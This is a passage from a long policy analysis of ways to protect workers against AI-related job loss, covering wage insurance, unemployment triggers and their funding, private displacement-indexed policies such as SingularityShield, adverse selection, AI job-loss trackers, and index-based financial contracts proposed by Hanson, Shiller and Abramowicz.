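The trade programme would have paid nothing, because the new job pays more than its $50,000 limit. If Congress revived the programme and removed only that limit, payments of half the pay gap, or $20,000 a year, would reach the $10,000 lifetime cap after six months. Litan's 2015 formula would pay its yearly maximum of $10,000 for two years if it had no limit on pay in the new job.

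| | Total paid over two years | Share of the lost pay |
|---|---|---|
| Trade programme | $0 | 0% |
| Trade programme without the $50,000 limit | $10,000 | 12.5% |
| Litan's 2015 formula | $20,000 | 25% |

The yearly cap also changes the incentive for well-paid workers. For the machinist in the trade programme, a better offer meant a smaller subsidy, but the analyst would collect the same $10,000 a year from a job at $60,000, $80,000 or $100,000, because half the lost pay is at least $10,000 in each case. The capped scheme therefore works like a flat bonus for going back to work. It gives these workers no extra reason to accept a poor offer, which removes much of the moral hazard, but an analyst who takes the $80,000 job still goes without three quarters of the lost pay.

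A $10,000 bonus is small compared with a $120,000 salary, so an analyst with savings might well keep looking. A higher cap would protect such people better, but the cost would be hard to justify to a cleaner whose taxes helped pay for it.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Horwitz and Moller's wage insurance would pay only when AI caused the pay cut, so somebody would have to establish the cause. A bank might close 200 call-centre jobs in a year when it installed a chatbot, moved some calls to the Philippines and lost mortgage customers to high interest rates, after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Attributing 60 of those job losses to AI means claiming that the bank would have kept 60 of the workers without the chatbot. No document records what the bank would have done, and nobody could identify the 60 workers. Investigators in the trade programme struggled with the same question,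 even though they had customs records.

Managers know the most about why they laid workers off, but they have reasons to misstate the cause. A Brookings article on AI and the workforce discusses the charge of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs that actually correct earlier over-hiring. Investors may prefer hearing that a firm is automating to hearing that it misjudged demand. If the law taxed firms for AI layoffs, managers would have a reason to blame something else. If workers received a payment for AI layoffs, they would want AI listed as the cause, and employers would have little reason to dispute it unless they were paying.

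Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that give advance notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation or AI contributed. No employer ticked it in the first months. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed collecting broader data. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill, substantially because of AI.

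Counting unfilled positions is the bill's best feature, since the damage so far has shown up as slower hiring. But the bill would still collect employers' own opinions about their motives. It would also miss a translation agency that closes because its clients bought a rival's software, since an agency that never adopted AI would truthfully report no AI layoffs. Anthropic would ask for data an outsider can check, such as how intensively a firm uses AI and how productive workers are at each level of use. Those data could show that employment falls faster at firms that use AI heavily, but not why a particular person lost a job, which a claims officer needs to know.

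Even for the whole economy, it is hard to separate AI's effects on jobs from other causes. *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, from Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI, cites research that points to remote work as a plausible cause of weaker junior hiring. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, so a study that looks at only remote work or only AI may attribute the effects of one to the other. Recessions also make AI's effects hard to identify. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. A firm may have had the software for years and use it to replace people only when sales fall, which from outside looks like an ordinary layoff.

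For these reasons, most of the plans ignore the cause of a job loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from a think tank close to the labour movement, aims to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Fairness also supports this approach, since two clerks of the same age who lost the same salary need the same help, whether they were replaced by a chatbot or laid off because a customer went bankrupt. Horwitz and Moller's condition might make wage insurance cheaper and easier to sell to voters, but it would bring back the trade programme's petitions and investigators to establish a cause that leaves much less evidence.

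### The unemployment rate as a trigger

A trigger based on the unemployment rate avoids having to establish whether AI caused the job losses, but it can start benefits late or not at all. If AI put 2 million Americans out of work next year and nothing else changed, the unemployment rate in a labour force of 170 million would rise from 4.0% to about 5.2%, assuming they all kept looking for jobs. If half of them stopped looking, the rate would be about 4.6%, because only people looking for work count as unemployed. Both figures are well below the 8.5% in Wyden's bill and the 10% in Anthropic's second tier, so the extra benefits would not start.

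High thresholds suit deep recessions. Since 1970 the national unemployment rate has reached 8.5% in four periods: 1975, 1981 to 1983, 2009 to 2011 and 2020. It reached 10% in only the last three. The recession that began in December 2007 was 15 months old when the rate passed 8.5%, so a worker dismissed at the start would have used up 26 weeks of benefits long before then. If job losses from automation cluster in a recession's first year, most would come before such a trigger took effect.

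The United States already has a trigger of this kind in the Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970 and adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic observes that the programme's triggers often come late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Part of the difficulty is that unemployment must be both high and rising. Under the optional rule that some states use, the rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. A state where unemployment rose to 9% and stayed there would therefore lose its extra weeks after about two years. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, this rule would withdraw support just as it became clear that the jobs were not coming back.

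Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and published monthly. Anthropic would also have governments watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but it does not say how far any of these would have to move before a tier began. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) would replace the unemployment rate with an index of job disruption, because the official rate misses people who stop looking for work. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would also solve this problem, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes that figure.

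Automatic triggers have one clear advantage over leaving the decision to Congress, which is that the parties can agree on them before layoffs begin. In late 2026 nobody knows which party will hold power when unemployment next rises, or which workers will lose most, so both parties have some reason to agree on a rule. Without one, Congress has to weigh each extension against everything else in the budget once the layoffs come.

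### What cover would cost, and who would pay

The displacement figures give a rough estimate of what wage insurance would cost. About 1.1 million workers with at least three years in their jobs are displaced each year. Two thirds of them find work within the survey's period, and about half of those earn less than before, so about 370,000 people a year could claim. Paying them the trade programme's average of $5,600 each would cost $2.1 billion. Covering displaced workers with shorter service at the same rates would bring the total to almost $5 billion, fairly close to Litan's 2005 estimate of about $6 billion after adjusting for inflation. Higher caps for office workers would raise the cost, and a severe recession would multiply it. Employers displaced about 15 million people from 2007 to 2009, twice as many as in the latest three years.

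Longer unemployment benefits cost far more. If 3 million people each drew an extra 26 weeks at $450 a week, the cost would be about $35 billion.

Litan would pay for wage insurance by raising the federal unemployment tax, which in most states is 0.6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $42 a year. Raising $5 billion from about 159 million jobs would add $31 per job, which would increase the tax by nearly three quarters but is very little compared with a salary. The $7,000 ceiling makes this an odd way to fund wage insurance, because an employer would owe the same for a cleaner as for a lawyer, even though the lawyer would have the larger claim.

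State unemployment taxes give firms some reason to avoid layoffs, because a firm that lays off many people pays a higher rate afterwards. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* describes how caps on the increases weaken this incentive. A firm already paying the highest rate can dismiss another thousand people at no further cost, and other employers cover the difference. If a flat tax funded wage insurance, a firm's tax rate would not depend on its layoffs at all. A firm might even find layoffs easier to carry out if its staff knew that the government would make up part of their lost pay.

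Most of the 2026 plans would instead raise money from the owners of capital. Horwitz and Moller would tax capital gains and dividends more like wages, at rates that rise with income, after a separate standard deduction of $31,500 for a married couple. They estimate that this would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also tax gains that now escape tax when the owner dies, and they cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that this would raise more than $200 billion over ten years. Together the two changes would raise some $60 billion a year, enough to pay for wage insurance many times over and for the longer benefits in the example above, though Horwitz and Moller also want to spend on schools and apprenticeships.

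InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* reports that OpenAI suggests relying more on capital gains and corporate income taxes and exploring "taxes related to automated labor". Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use. The government could measure AI use by computing power, revenue or the amount of text that models process. Anthropic proposes no rates and describes the taxes as candidates for research. Both companies would owe some of these taxes, so the rates they would accept matter more than how many taxes they list.

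The choice of tax affects the stability of a plan's funding as well as its fairness. A payroll tax brings in less when employment and wages fall, which is when claims rise. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a tax on capital brings in more then, so it works as a hedge for the government. Anthropic argues that, because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital across the tax system as a whole, such a shift would shrink the government's share of a growing economy as the cost of supporting workers rose.

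The hedge is imperfect because competition may pass most of AI's gains to customers as lower prices instead of to shareholders as profits. A recession that begins with a crash in AI shares would also cut capital gains revenue and jobs together, and the government would have to borrow, as it did in 2020. Anthropic accepts borrowing for a sudden rise in unemployment but warns that large deficits and recent inflation may leave less room for it. If a fiscal crisis coincided with the layoffs, Anthropic would favor measures that need no new spending, including a requirement for private insurance.

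### Whether safety nets keep people out of work

Several writers oppose such plans altogether. Solon, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, contend that earlier efforts to help workers move to new jobs did little for those workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that repeating them now could leave millions idle. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from the trade programme. Workers just under 50, who could draw its long benefits but not wage insurance, took almost a year and a half on average to find a new job. Equitable Growth (2026), which favours more public help, also calls past efforts to help places hit by trade largely unsuccessful.

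Their objection applies most strongly to long benefits tied to training. It applies much less to wage insurance, which pays nothing until a person is back at work and which shortened the time out of work in the American study. The rest of the trade programme also had some success. An earlier study by Hyman, one of the wage insurance researchers, compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the yearly gain had faded away by the end.

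How much long benefits discourage work also depends on how many jobs are available. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to stop people looking for work and helped families keep buying essentials. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, considers the effect on work limited in general, and even less important if AI makes jobs scarce across the economy for a long time. This is a good argument for Wyden's decision to offer 52 weeks of benefits only when unemployment is high, but a poor one for offering them when unemployment is 4%.

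Fraud is another serious objection. AEI, a free-market think tank, points to Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the temporary scheme for gig workers, the self-employed and others outside ordinary unemployment insurance. About 36% of its payments were improper, and an Illinois audit found that identity thieves had taken half of the scheme's cheques in the state. Together with other temporary programmes, the scheme lost more than $200 billion to fraud and error. AEI warns that Wyden wants to revive the scheme permanently.

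AEI reports that 95% of confirmed unemployment fraud in California involved the pandemic scheme. States check ordinary claims against the wages that employers report, but the pandemic scheme at first accepted applicants' own statements of what they had earned. This suggests that the main fraud risk comes from covering people whose earnings nobody reports, which states could reduce by collecting those records before the next emergency. Anthropic recommends new computer systems that check identities immediately and match claims across states. Many states still use the old systems, which took months to implement the emergency extensions.

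### Whether to strengthen unemployment insurance instead

Some people who favour generous support for workers do not want a new programme. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for ordinary unemployment insurance over targeted schemes because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. The case is strong. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, pays regardless of why the job disappeared, and helps people with no job, who are usually worse off than people with lower-paid ones. A new scheme would take years to become known. After the trade programme's wage insurance had run for years, only about half of eligible workers had heard of it. If money is short, it would probably do more good to spend the first dollar on longer and higher unemployment benefits than on wage insurance.

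One counterargument is that unemployment insurance reaches too few people. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, almost 75% of jobless people who might have qualified did not apply, and claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. Equitable Growth notes elsewhere that the system excludes gig workers, the self-employed and almost all entry-level workers. Wyden's bill would address some of these gaps by covering more kinds of workers. But raising benefits does not help people who never claim them. Union-run offices, automatic enrolment or simpler forms might help them more than extra weeks of benefits would.

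Unemployment insurance also leaves the analyst with the $40,000 pay cut unprotected once the new job begins. Stronger benefits without wage insurance would, if anything, encourage that person to wait longer before accepting it. The two work best together, since longer benefits encourage workers to keep searching and wage insurance encourages them to accept a job. The trade programme's results came from a scheme that offered both.

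### If the jobs do not come back

Wage insurance is designed for workers who need temporary help. The trade programme's two years gave a displaced worker time to learn a new job and perhaps to earn more in it. If AI permanently lowered what employers pay for financial analysis, a 45-year-old analyst who took the $80,000 job and kept it until 65 would lose $800,000 in pay. Litan's 2015 formula would replace $20,000 of that, or 2.5%. If there were too few jobs of any kind, the people who needed help most, those who couldn't find work, would get nothing from the subsidy. It might also push wages down by paying people to compete for the remaining jobs.

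Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour, and warns that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse by tying income more tightly to employment. Wage insurance fits that description, since it goes only to people with jobs. Anthropic still includes an enlarged version of it in its third tier, alongside payments for people without work. It also lists universal basic income, public investment funds and shared ownership of AI companies as possibilities, but says it is not ready to recommend any of them.

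Marinescu proposes that governments prepare two safety nets. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, they should insure people against lost income and help them move into other industries. If unemployment is high and persistent, they should guarantee an income and worry less about pushing people into work. Similarly, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compare eleven policies partly by how well they would hold up in different economic futures.

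It would be hard to know when to switch from one safety net to the other. For its first two years, a permanent fall in demand for labour would look much like a bad recession, and politicians would be under pressure to keep extending the temporary measures. Mills proposes that Congress pass a tax on corporate equity now that would take effect only if the disruption index reached its trigger. Firms and workers would know the rule in advance, but Congress could repeal the tax before it started, and the companies that expected to owe it would have good reason to lobby for repeal.

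Temporary wage insurance is still reasonable despite these problems. It costs a few billion dollars a year at present levels of displacement, it has worked once in the United States, and an expiry date would let Congress end it if conditions changed. But it covers individual workers who move to a worse-paid job, and no version of it could insure a whole occupation against losing its value.

### What Congress has enacted

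By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the seven plans or revived the trade programme, and Wyden's bill had no Republican co-sponsor. The closest Congress has come is a system of investment accounts for newborn children, which will pay nothing to anyone laid off this decade. Anthropic would like to extend the accounts to adults.

An American who loses a job to AI has the same protection as any other unemployed worker. The Extended Benefits programme provides extra weeks of benefits only if unemployment in the worker's state rises far enough.

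## Private policies that pay when AI takes a job

Several companies have announced private insurance policies for people who lose their jobs to AI, but there is no public sign that anyone has bought one. Singularity, a start-up, announced the most detailed plan from London in May 2025. It would have sold a displacement-indexed contract, which pays when a published measure of job loss passes a set level.

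### SingularityShield

Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI job loss insurance unveiled by YC-backed Singularity* (2025) reproduces the company's announcement of SingularityShield. The policy would pay up to 50% of a worker's take-home pay on each normal payday for 3, 6 or 12 months, depending on the cover chosen. It would pay only if the employer laid the worker off and Singularity's own AI-Displacement Risk Index for that occupation passed an agreed threshold. The worker would then upload the layoff notice, and payments would start without an adjuster.

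A layoff notice shows that someone lost a job but not that AI was the reason, and even the employer's records may not show that. The index is a substitute for this proof, but it covers a whole occupation, so it is the same for a paralegal replaced by software and one whose firm went bankrupt.

Singularity planned to build the index from more than 250 signals, including securities filings, earnings calls, press releases, sector layoff trackers, executives' social media posts, and the notices that American law requires large employers to give before mass layoffs. The data sources would vary by occupation and location, and the company promised to publish the weight it gave to each.

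Many of these signals come from company announcements. A large software firm's layoffs could appear in a press release, an earnings call, a legal notice and the chief executive's posts, and so be counted several times. If fifty small accountancy firms each dismissed one bookkeeper, the index would probably not change. The official sources that Singularity named are also American, although it meant to sell in Britain from the start.

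Singularity claimed the backing of "established insurers and reinsurers" but named none. Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?*, a trade report on the launch, reports that the company still intended to find these partners, perhaps at Lloyd's of London or among licensed American carriers. Customers could not yet get an instant price. The company also claimed backing from Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, but Y Combinator's *Singularity*, an entry in its company directory, describes a Los Angeles firm that builds counter-weapon systems. The insurance start-up may be listed there under another name. No insurer has since publicly confirmed a role, and no sale or payout has been reported, so SingularityShield is best treated as a product that was announced but never shown to be on sale.

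Other offers have got less far. Automation Assurance's *AI Insurance* is a web page that invites worried office workers to sign up for news of a launch. *AI Interruption Cover launched for victims of ChatGPT job losses*, published in 2023 by the Australian insurance company BizCover, was an April Fool's joke, according to its disclaimer. It offered up to 80% of income for a year.

Two proposals are more serious. *Automation Insurance*, from the research group Institute for the Future (IFTF), suggests a one-year policy that customers would extend month by month and that would pay for retraining instead of replacing wages. The premium would rise as an occupation came under threat, giving people a warning to change careers while they still had a job. Cover would also be most expensive for those who needed it most, although the proposal would limit each month's increase. In China, Liu Qingfeng,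 the founder of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, called for a government-led pilot of AI unemployment insurance, run by commercial insurers. Sun's *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* reports that Liu also wanted a dedicated fund for the most vulnerable jobs, so public money might carry some of the risk that private insurers avoid.

### Who would be paid, and when

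Suppose an insurer sells a policy like SingularityShield to 500 customer service representatives and 500 technical writers. Each takes home $4,000 a month and chooses six months of cover, so each claim costs the insurer $12,000. In one year, employers lay off 20 people in each group. AI causes 12 of the layoffs among the representatives and 8 among the writers, and the index passes its threshold only for the representatives.

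| | Customer service representatives | Technical writers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs to AI | 12, all paid | 8, none paid |
| Lost their jobs for other reasons | 8, all paid | 12, none paid |
| Total payments | $240,000 | $0 |

The index correctly identifies the occupation where AI did more damage, but the policy gives the wrong result for 16 of the 40 people. Eight representatives collect money for layoffs that had nothing to do with AI, and eight writers whom AI replaced get nothing. This mismatch is called basis risk, and a technical writer who bought the policy to protect a mortgage would discover it only after the layoff. A lower threshold would pay the eight writers, but it would also pay the twelve other writers who lost their jobs for unrelated reasons. If the insurer kept lowering it, the policy would become ordinary unemployment insurance.

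An index also concentrates claims in a few years. If the index has a one in ten chance of passing its threshold for a given occupation in any year, expected claims from the 500 representatives are a tenth of $240,000, or $24,000 a year, which is $48 each. In nine years out of ten the insurer pays nothing, and in the tenth it owes $240,000, ten times what it collected that year to cover claims. Without the index, the same 20 layoffs a year would cost a steady $480 per person.

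In this example, the correlation between any two representatives' claims is about 0.036, which is enough to make the standard deviation of total claims more than four times as large as it would be if claims were independent. The reality would probably be worse, because an index built partly from layoffs passes its threshold when layoffs are unusually high. If 60 representatives lost their jobs in such a year, claims would total $720,000.

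Moral hazard would remain, since a worker and an employer could agree to call a resignation a layoff. The payments might also be large enough to slow the worker's job search. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits, or $1,950 a month. With another $2,000 a month from the policy, someone who had earned $60,000 a year would receive $3,950 a month, almost as much as their previous take-home pay of $4,000. An insurer could prevent this by deducting state benefits from its payments.

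### Why private unemployment insurance has hardly existed

Insurers avoided covering job loss long before AI. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, attributes this to adverse selection. Workers know things about their own prospects that an insurer cannot find out, such as whether their manager has stopped inviting them to meetings.

Hendren used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans to estimate the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months, and later records whether they did. Because people may not report their true beliefs, he tested whether their answers helped predict later job losses after accounting for what an insurer could observe, including industry, occupation, demographics and past unemployment. The answers did help, so two workers who look identical to an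 insurer can have quite different risks and know it.

A made-up group of 10,000 workers with the same job title, age and work history shows how much damage this can do. Most privately expect a 1% chance of losing their job, some expect a higher chance, and 100 have practically been told to leave. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it has to charge one price that covers the claims of everyone who buys. The table shows what each group would pay if it bought cover together with every riskier group.

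| Risk the workers privately expect | Number of workers | Average risk in this group and all riskier groups | Extra they would pay over their own expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 3.1% | 210% |
| 3% | 2,000 | 8% | 167% |
| 10% | 900 | 18% | 80% |
| 90% | 100 | 90% | none |

To approximate how far above expected claims people will pay, economists often multiply the percentage fall in a household's spending after a job loss by its risk aversion, a measure of how much it dislikes risk. With a 10% fall in spending and a risk aversion of 3, a typical textbook value, a worker would pay about 30% above expected claims. At that level the first three groups decline, leaving the insurer with the 100 people who are almost certain to claim. It would have to charge them $22,500 for $25,000 of cover.

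In a 2015 draft of the study, Hendren estimated that a private market could exist only if workers accepted a markup of at least 75%, far more than estimates of what they would pay. In the published article, Hendren went further and concluded that private policies would lose money at any price. Hendren also found that when people learn a layoff may be coming, they start to cut their spending and their spouses become more likely to take jobs. Studies that measured only the fall in spending at the time of the layoff had therefore undervalued insurance. Correcting for this raised the estimate of what workers would pay, but the markup needed to cover the effect of their private knowledge was still much larger.

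The survey covers older workers and predates generative AI, so the exact markup may not apply to a 28-year-old programmer, but the underlying problem probably does. An office worker who has spent six months training a chatbot on the team's past cases knows more about their own layoff risk than an insurer could learn from any index of the occupation. Some AI layoffs will surprise workers as much as insurers, for example when a new model suddenly makes a product obsolete. Adverse selection would be weaker in those cases, but those shocks are also the most likely to hit many policyholders at once.

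Singularity's dashboard and immediate cover would have made adverse selection easier. The dashboard would have updated the index for a customer's occupation every month and alerted them when it neared the threshold, and cover would have started on the day they signed up. Anyone able to see the index before buying could have waited for it to climb. An insurer can respond with higher prices or a waiting period, but Hendren's respondents had useful information about the following 12 months, so a wait of a few weeks would not be enough. An employer or union that bought cover for all its workers or members would largely avoid the problem, as compulsory public schemes do.

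Few private policies have existed, and they were small. IncomeAssure, which American workers could buy in the 2010s, topped up state unemployment benefits to about half of the buyer's former pay, whatever the reason for the job loss. It appears to have stopped taking new customers around the time of the pandemic.

### Exposure to AI and jobs actually lost

An index run by a public body would at least remove Singularity's influence over its own trigger. Governments and universities have begun to publish such measures. Some estimate how much of a job AI could do, and others count people who have lost work. An insurance contract needs the latter, since a worker whose job AI could do may keep it for years.

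Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested how well exposure scores predict unemployment, using state unemployment office records from 2010 to 2020. Individual scores predicted little, and only a combination of several did well. A contract based on one exposure score would therefore have high basis risk even without manipulation.

California launched a tracker in the summer of 2026 that combines the two kinds of measure (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*). People who apply for unemployment benefits pick their old occupation from a list, and the tracker assigns that occupation two AI exposure scores. One reflects whether language models could at least halve the time its tasks take, and the other reflects how often people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. The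 tracker counts monthly claims from occupations with high, moderate and low scores.

Through May 2026 the researchers found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase. But monthly claims from workers in these occupations who had a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area.

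To check that the tracker could detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Claims from these firms had been steady at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people in highly exposed occupations. Roughly 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. This shows that the tracker quickly picks up layoffs of exposed workers, but not that AI caused them, because the researchers chose the firms partly on the firms' own explanations. California Policy Lab acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) that no existing dataset can definitively identify whether AI caused a particular job loss.

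Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), which presents Tufts University's American AI Jobs Risk Index, projects that AI will put 9.3 million American jobs at risk over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt it. The index distinguishes exposure from vulnerability, which it defines as the chance that exposure leads to job loss. Web and digital interface designers, for instance, have the highest possible exposure score of 100, but their projected job loss is 55%. The central projection equals 1.9 to 4.7 million jobs a year, compared with about 2.5 million displaced annually for all reasons in recent years. It excludes new jobs that AI creates.

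This index might help a state decide where to offer retraining, but it would make a poor trigger for payouts. It could rise because researchers changed an assumption about adoption, even if nobody had lost a job, or stay flat through a wave of layoffs until the next update.

### What a trustworthy index would need

California's unemployment claims show how hard it would be to write a contract even on a careful count of job losses. A policy that paid graduates in highly exposed occupations when their claims rose 50% above the November 2022 level would have paid in July 2023, during a rise that Hyman and colleagues think probably reflected the labour market's adjustment after the pandemic. In May 2026, when the pandemic was a less convincing explanation, claims were only about 23% above the November 2022 level, too low for the policy to pay. A similar policy in force in March 2020 would have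 paid almost everyone, for a reason unrelated to AI. Claims were so high from then until January 2022 that the researchers leave those months off their charts.

A contract that pays out based on unemployment claims would have to fix the exposure scores, the seasonal adjustment and the date of the deciding figure before anyone bought it. Otherwise, each side could pick the number that suited it. According to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), highly exposed occupations produced about 49,800 claims in October 2026 when exposure is measured by what AI could do, and 64,500 when it is measured by how people use Claude, both as three-month averages. In September, claims from these occupations rose modestly after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted averages fell by 4.4% and 9.1%. The lab may also revise past months as late claims come in.

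The choice of data also determines who could tamper with a trigger. Constantz (2026), in *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow*, reports that Connecticut has followed New York in passing a measure that uses layoff notices to track AI's role. Employers fill in those notices, and New York's early returns suggest they may leave AI out.

| Measure | What it captures | Who could influence it |
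|---|---|---|
| Singularity's index (announced) | Layoffs and what companies say about AI | Singularity, through the weights, and executives, through their statements |
| California's tracker (published monthly) | Unemployment claims, grouped by exposure to AI | Claimants, who choose their own occupation, and whoever updates the exposure scores |
| Tufts's index (published) | Projected job losses | The researchers, through their assumptions |
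| New York's layoff notices (in use) | Employers' own account of AI's role | Employers |

California's tracker is the best starting point of the four. One claimant who picks the wrong occupation barely changes a monthly total of about 50,000, and an employer would struggle to hide a mass layoff from the benefits office. But no one checks the occupations claimants pick, and an insurer would have to record each customer's occupation when selling the policy instead of relying on the one they pick after losing the job.

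The count misses gig workers, people who never claim, many young workers who have not earned enough to qualify, and anyone employers did not hire in the first place. The published figures also group occupations by exposure, so an insurer could not use them to write a policy for paralegals alone. State confidentiality rules hide very small counts. Narrower groups would reduce basis risk, but layoffs at a single large employer could then push an occupation past its threshold.

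An independent body would have to run the index, with its method fixed for the life of the policies and a replacement named in case publication stopped. The insurer would still have to estimate how often the index would pass its threshold. California's records begin in January 2017, and the only enormous surge since then came from the COVID-19 pandemic, so they give an insurer almost no basis for pricing coverage for a large wave of AI layoffs.

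## Investments that gain value if machines replace workers

Insurers have almost no data for pricing insurance against a wave of AI layoffs. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would let investors set the price instead. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes a contract that would pay workers if machines took most jobs. The contract is only a proposal, but anyone with savings can already buy shares in AI companies, which may protect workers in a similar way.

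### Splitting a fund in two

Hanson first defines the event, for example as a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, by a stated deadline. This rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is a little over 60% in the United States.

Next, a trust collects assets that would probably keep much of their value whether or not the event happened, such as global index funds of stocks, bonds and property. For each fund share it holds, the trust issues two certificates. One turns into the fund share if the event happens by the deadline, and the other turns into the fund share if it doesn't happen by then. The pair is therefore always worth one fund share, so the trust takes no risk.

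Workers buy the certificates that pay if the event happens, and investors buy the others. Suppose a fund share costs $100 and the worker's certificate sells for $3. The investor's certificate should then sell for $97, because traders could profit from any other price by buying or selling pairs. A worker who wants $300,000 of cover buys 3,000 certificates for $9,000, and investors pay $291,000 for the 3,000 matching certificates.

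If the event happens, the worker receives 3,000 fund shares and sells them over time to pay living expenses, while the investors lose their $291,000. If the deadline passes first, the worker's certificates are worthless and the investors have bought $100 shares for $97 each. On a ten-year contract, the discount raises the investors' return about 0.3 percentage points a year above the fund's.

The worker might not have to wait for the event. If it began to look likely and the certificate's price rose from $3 to $30, someone who lost a job early could sell all 3,000 for $90,000. As the deadline approached, workers would switch to certificates with a later deadline. The switch could be expensive if investors came to expect the event soon after the old deadline, because the old certificates would lose value while the new ones rose in price.

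The trust handles correlated losses well because it already holds a fund share for every claim, but it ties up a lot of wealth. Covering one American worker in ten for $300,000 would take about $5.1 trillion of fund shares. In *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, Abramowicz puts the capital of the world's reinsurers at under $1 trillion. But people who already own fund shares could supply them by depositing a share with the trust, selling the worker's certificate for $3 and keeping the other certificate.

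That would be a poor trade for a pension fund, which would lose its shares just as its members lost their jobs. It would suit investors who think the event almost impossible, or who own so many AI shares that they would be rich if it happened.

### What $300 a year would buy

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about 1% of the wage, or $300 a year. This is correct for a single year's pay, but if machines took most jobs, a worker would probably need an income for decades. Replacing $30,000 a year for 25 years takes $750,000, ignoring investment returns. At a 1% yearly risk, insuring that amount would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of the wage.

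The $3 price in the example is based on a much smaller risk than Hanson's 1% a year, which adds up to about 9.6% over ten years. At that risk, if the fund were worth the same either way, the certificate would cost around $9.60. Insuring ten years of the worker's wages, or $300,000, would cost $28,700, almost a full year's wages.

Hanson suggests that workers buy coverage gradually, and that technology firms, cities or regions could buy some for their employees or residents. One reader of Overcoming Bias adds that even a lump sum too small to live on would help a laid-off worker retrain. That is reasonable, but a payout that small would be more like severance pay than a replacement for a career.

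The trigger is a bigger weakness. If a third of American workers lost their jobs and kept searching, the participation rate would not fall. If machines replaced two thirds of all workers and everyone they replaced stopped looking for work, the rate would be about 20%, still too high to trigger a payment. A slow decline over 15 years might never trigger the contract, and the rate would not change if workers stayed employed at half their former pay.

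Selling certificates early would not solve this, because their price would rise only if investors expected the full event. A better trigger would be the share of adults who have jobs, with separate certificates for falls to 50%, 40% and 30%. The certificates for smaller falls would cost more because they would be more likely to pay out.

### Insurance for a livelihood

In his book *The New Financial Order*, Robert Shiller, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, proposed a way to cover gradual losses. His "livelihood insurance" would pay when the average income of people in an occupation fell below a set level, whatever the cause. In his example, a biochemist trains in recombinant DNA technology, a method of combining genes, and the field then disappoints. The policy would pay half the decline in the average income of everyone who started in that field, including those who later left it.

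An earnings index can understate losses if it excludes people who leave the occupation. Suppose 100 translators earn $60,000 each, and software pushes 60 of them into jobs paying $35,000 while the other 40 keep their pay. An index of working translators would show no loss, but average earnings for the original 100 would fall by a quarter, to $45,000.

Shiller also wanted payments to depend partly on each person's own income. Abramowicz, a law professor writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, would drop that condition. In his example, restaurant workers earn an average of $25,000, and a security pays a dollar for every dollar the average falls below 90% of that level, or $22,500. If the average fell to $20,000, each security would pay $2,500, even to a holder who had found a better job. Like other index contracts, this one would avoid moral hazard. Adverse selection should also be weak, because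 a worker who knows their boss plans layoffs still knows little about the occupation's average income.

Under the same terms, the translators' policy would start paying only once their index fell below $54,000, and each holder would receive $9,000, a little over a third of the $25,000 a year that a displaced translator had lost. One-year policies would cover only changes during that year. Once investors expected software to replace translators, the next year's policy would start from the lower income or cost much more.

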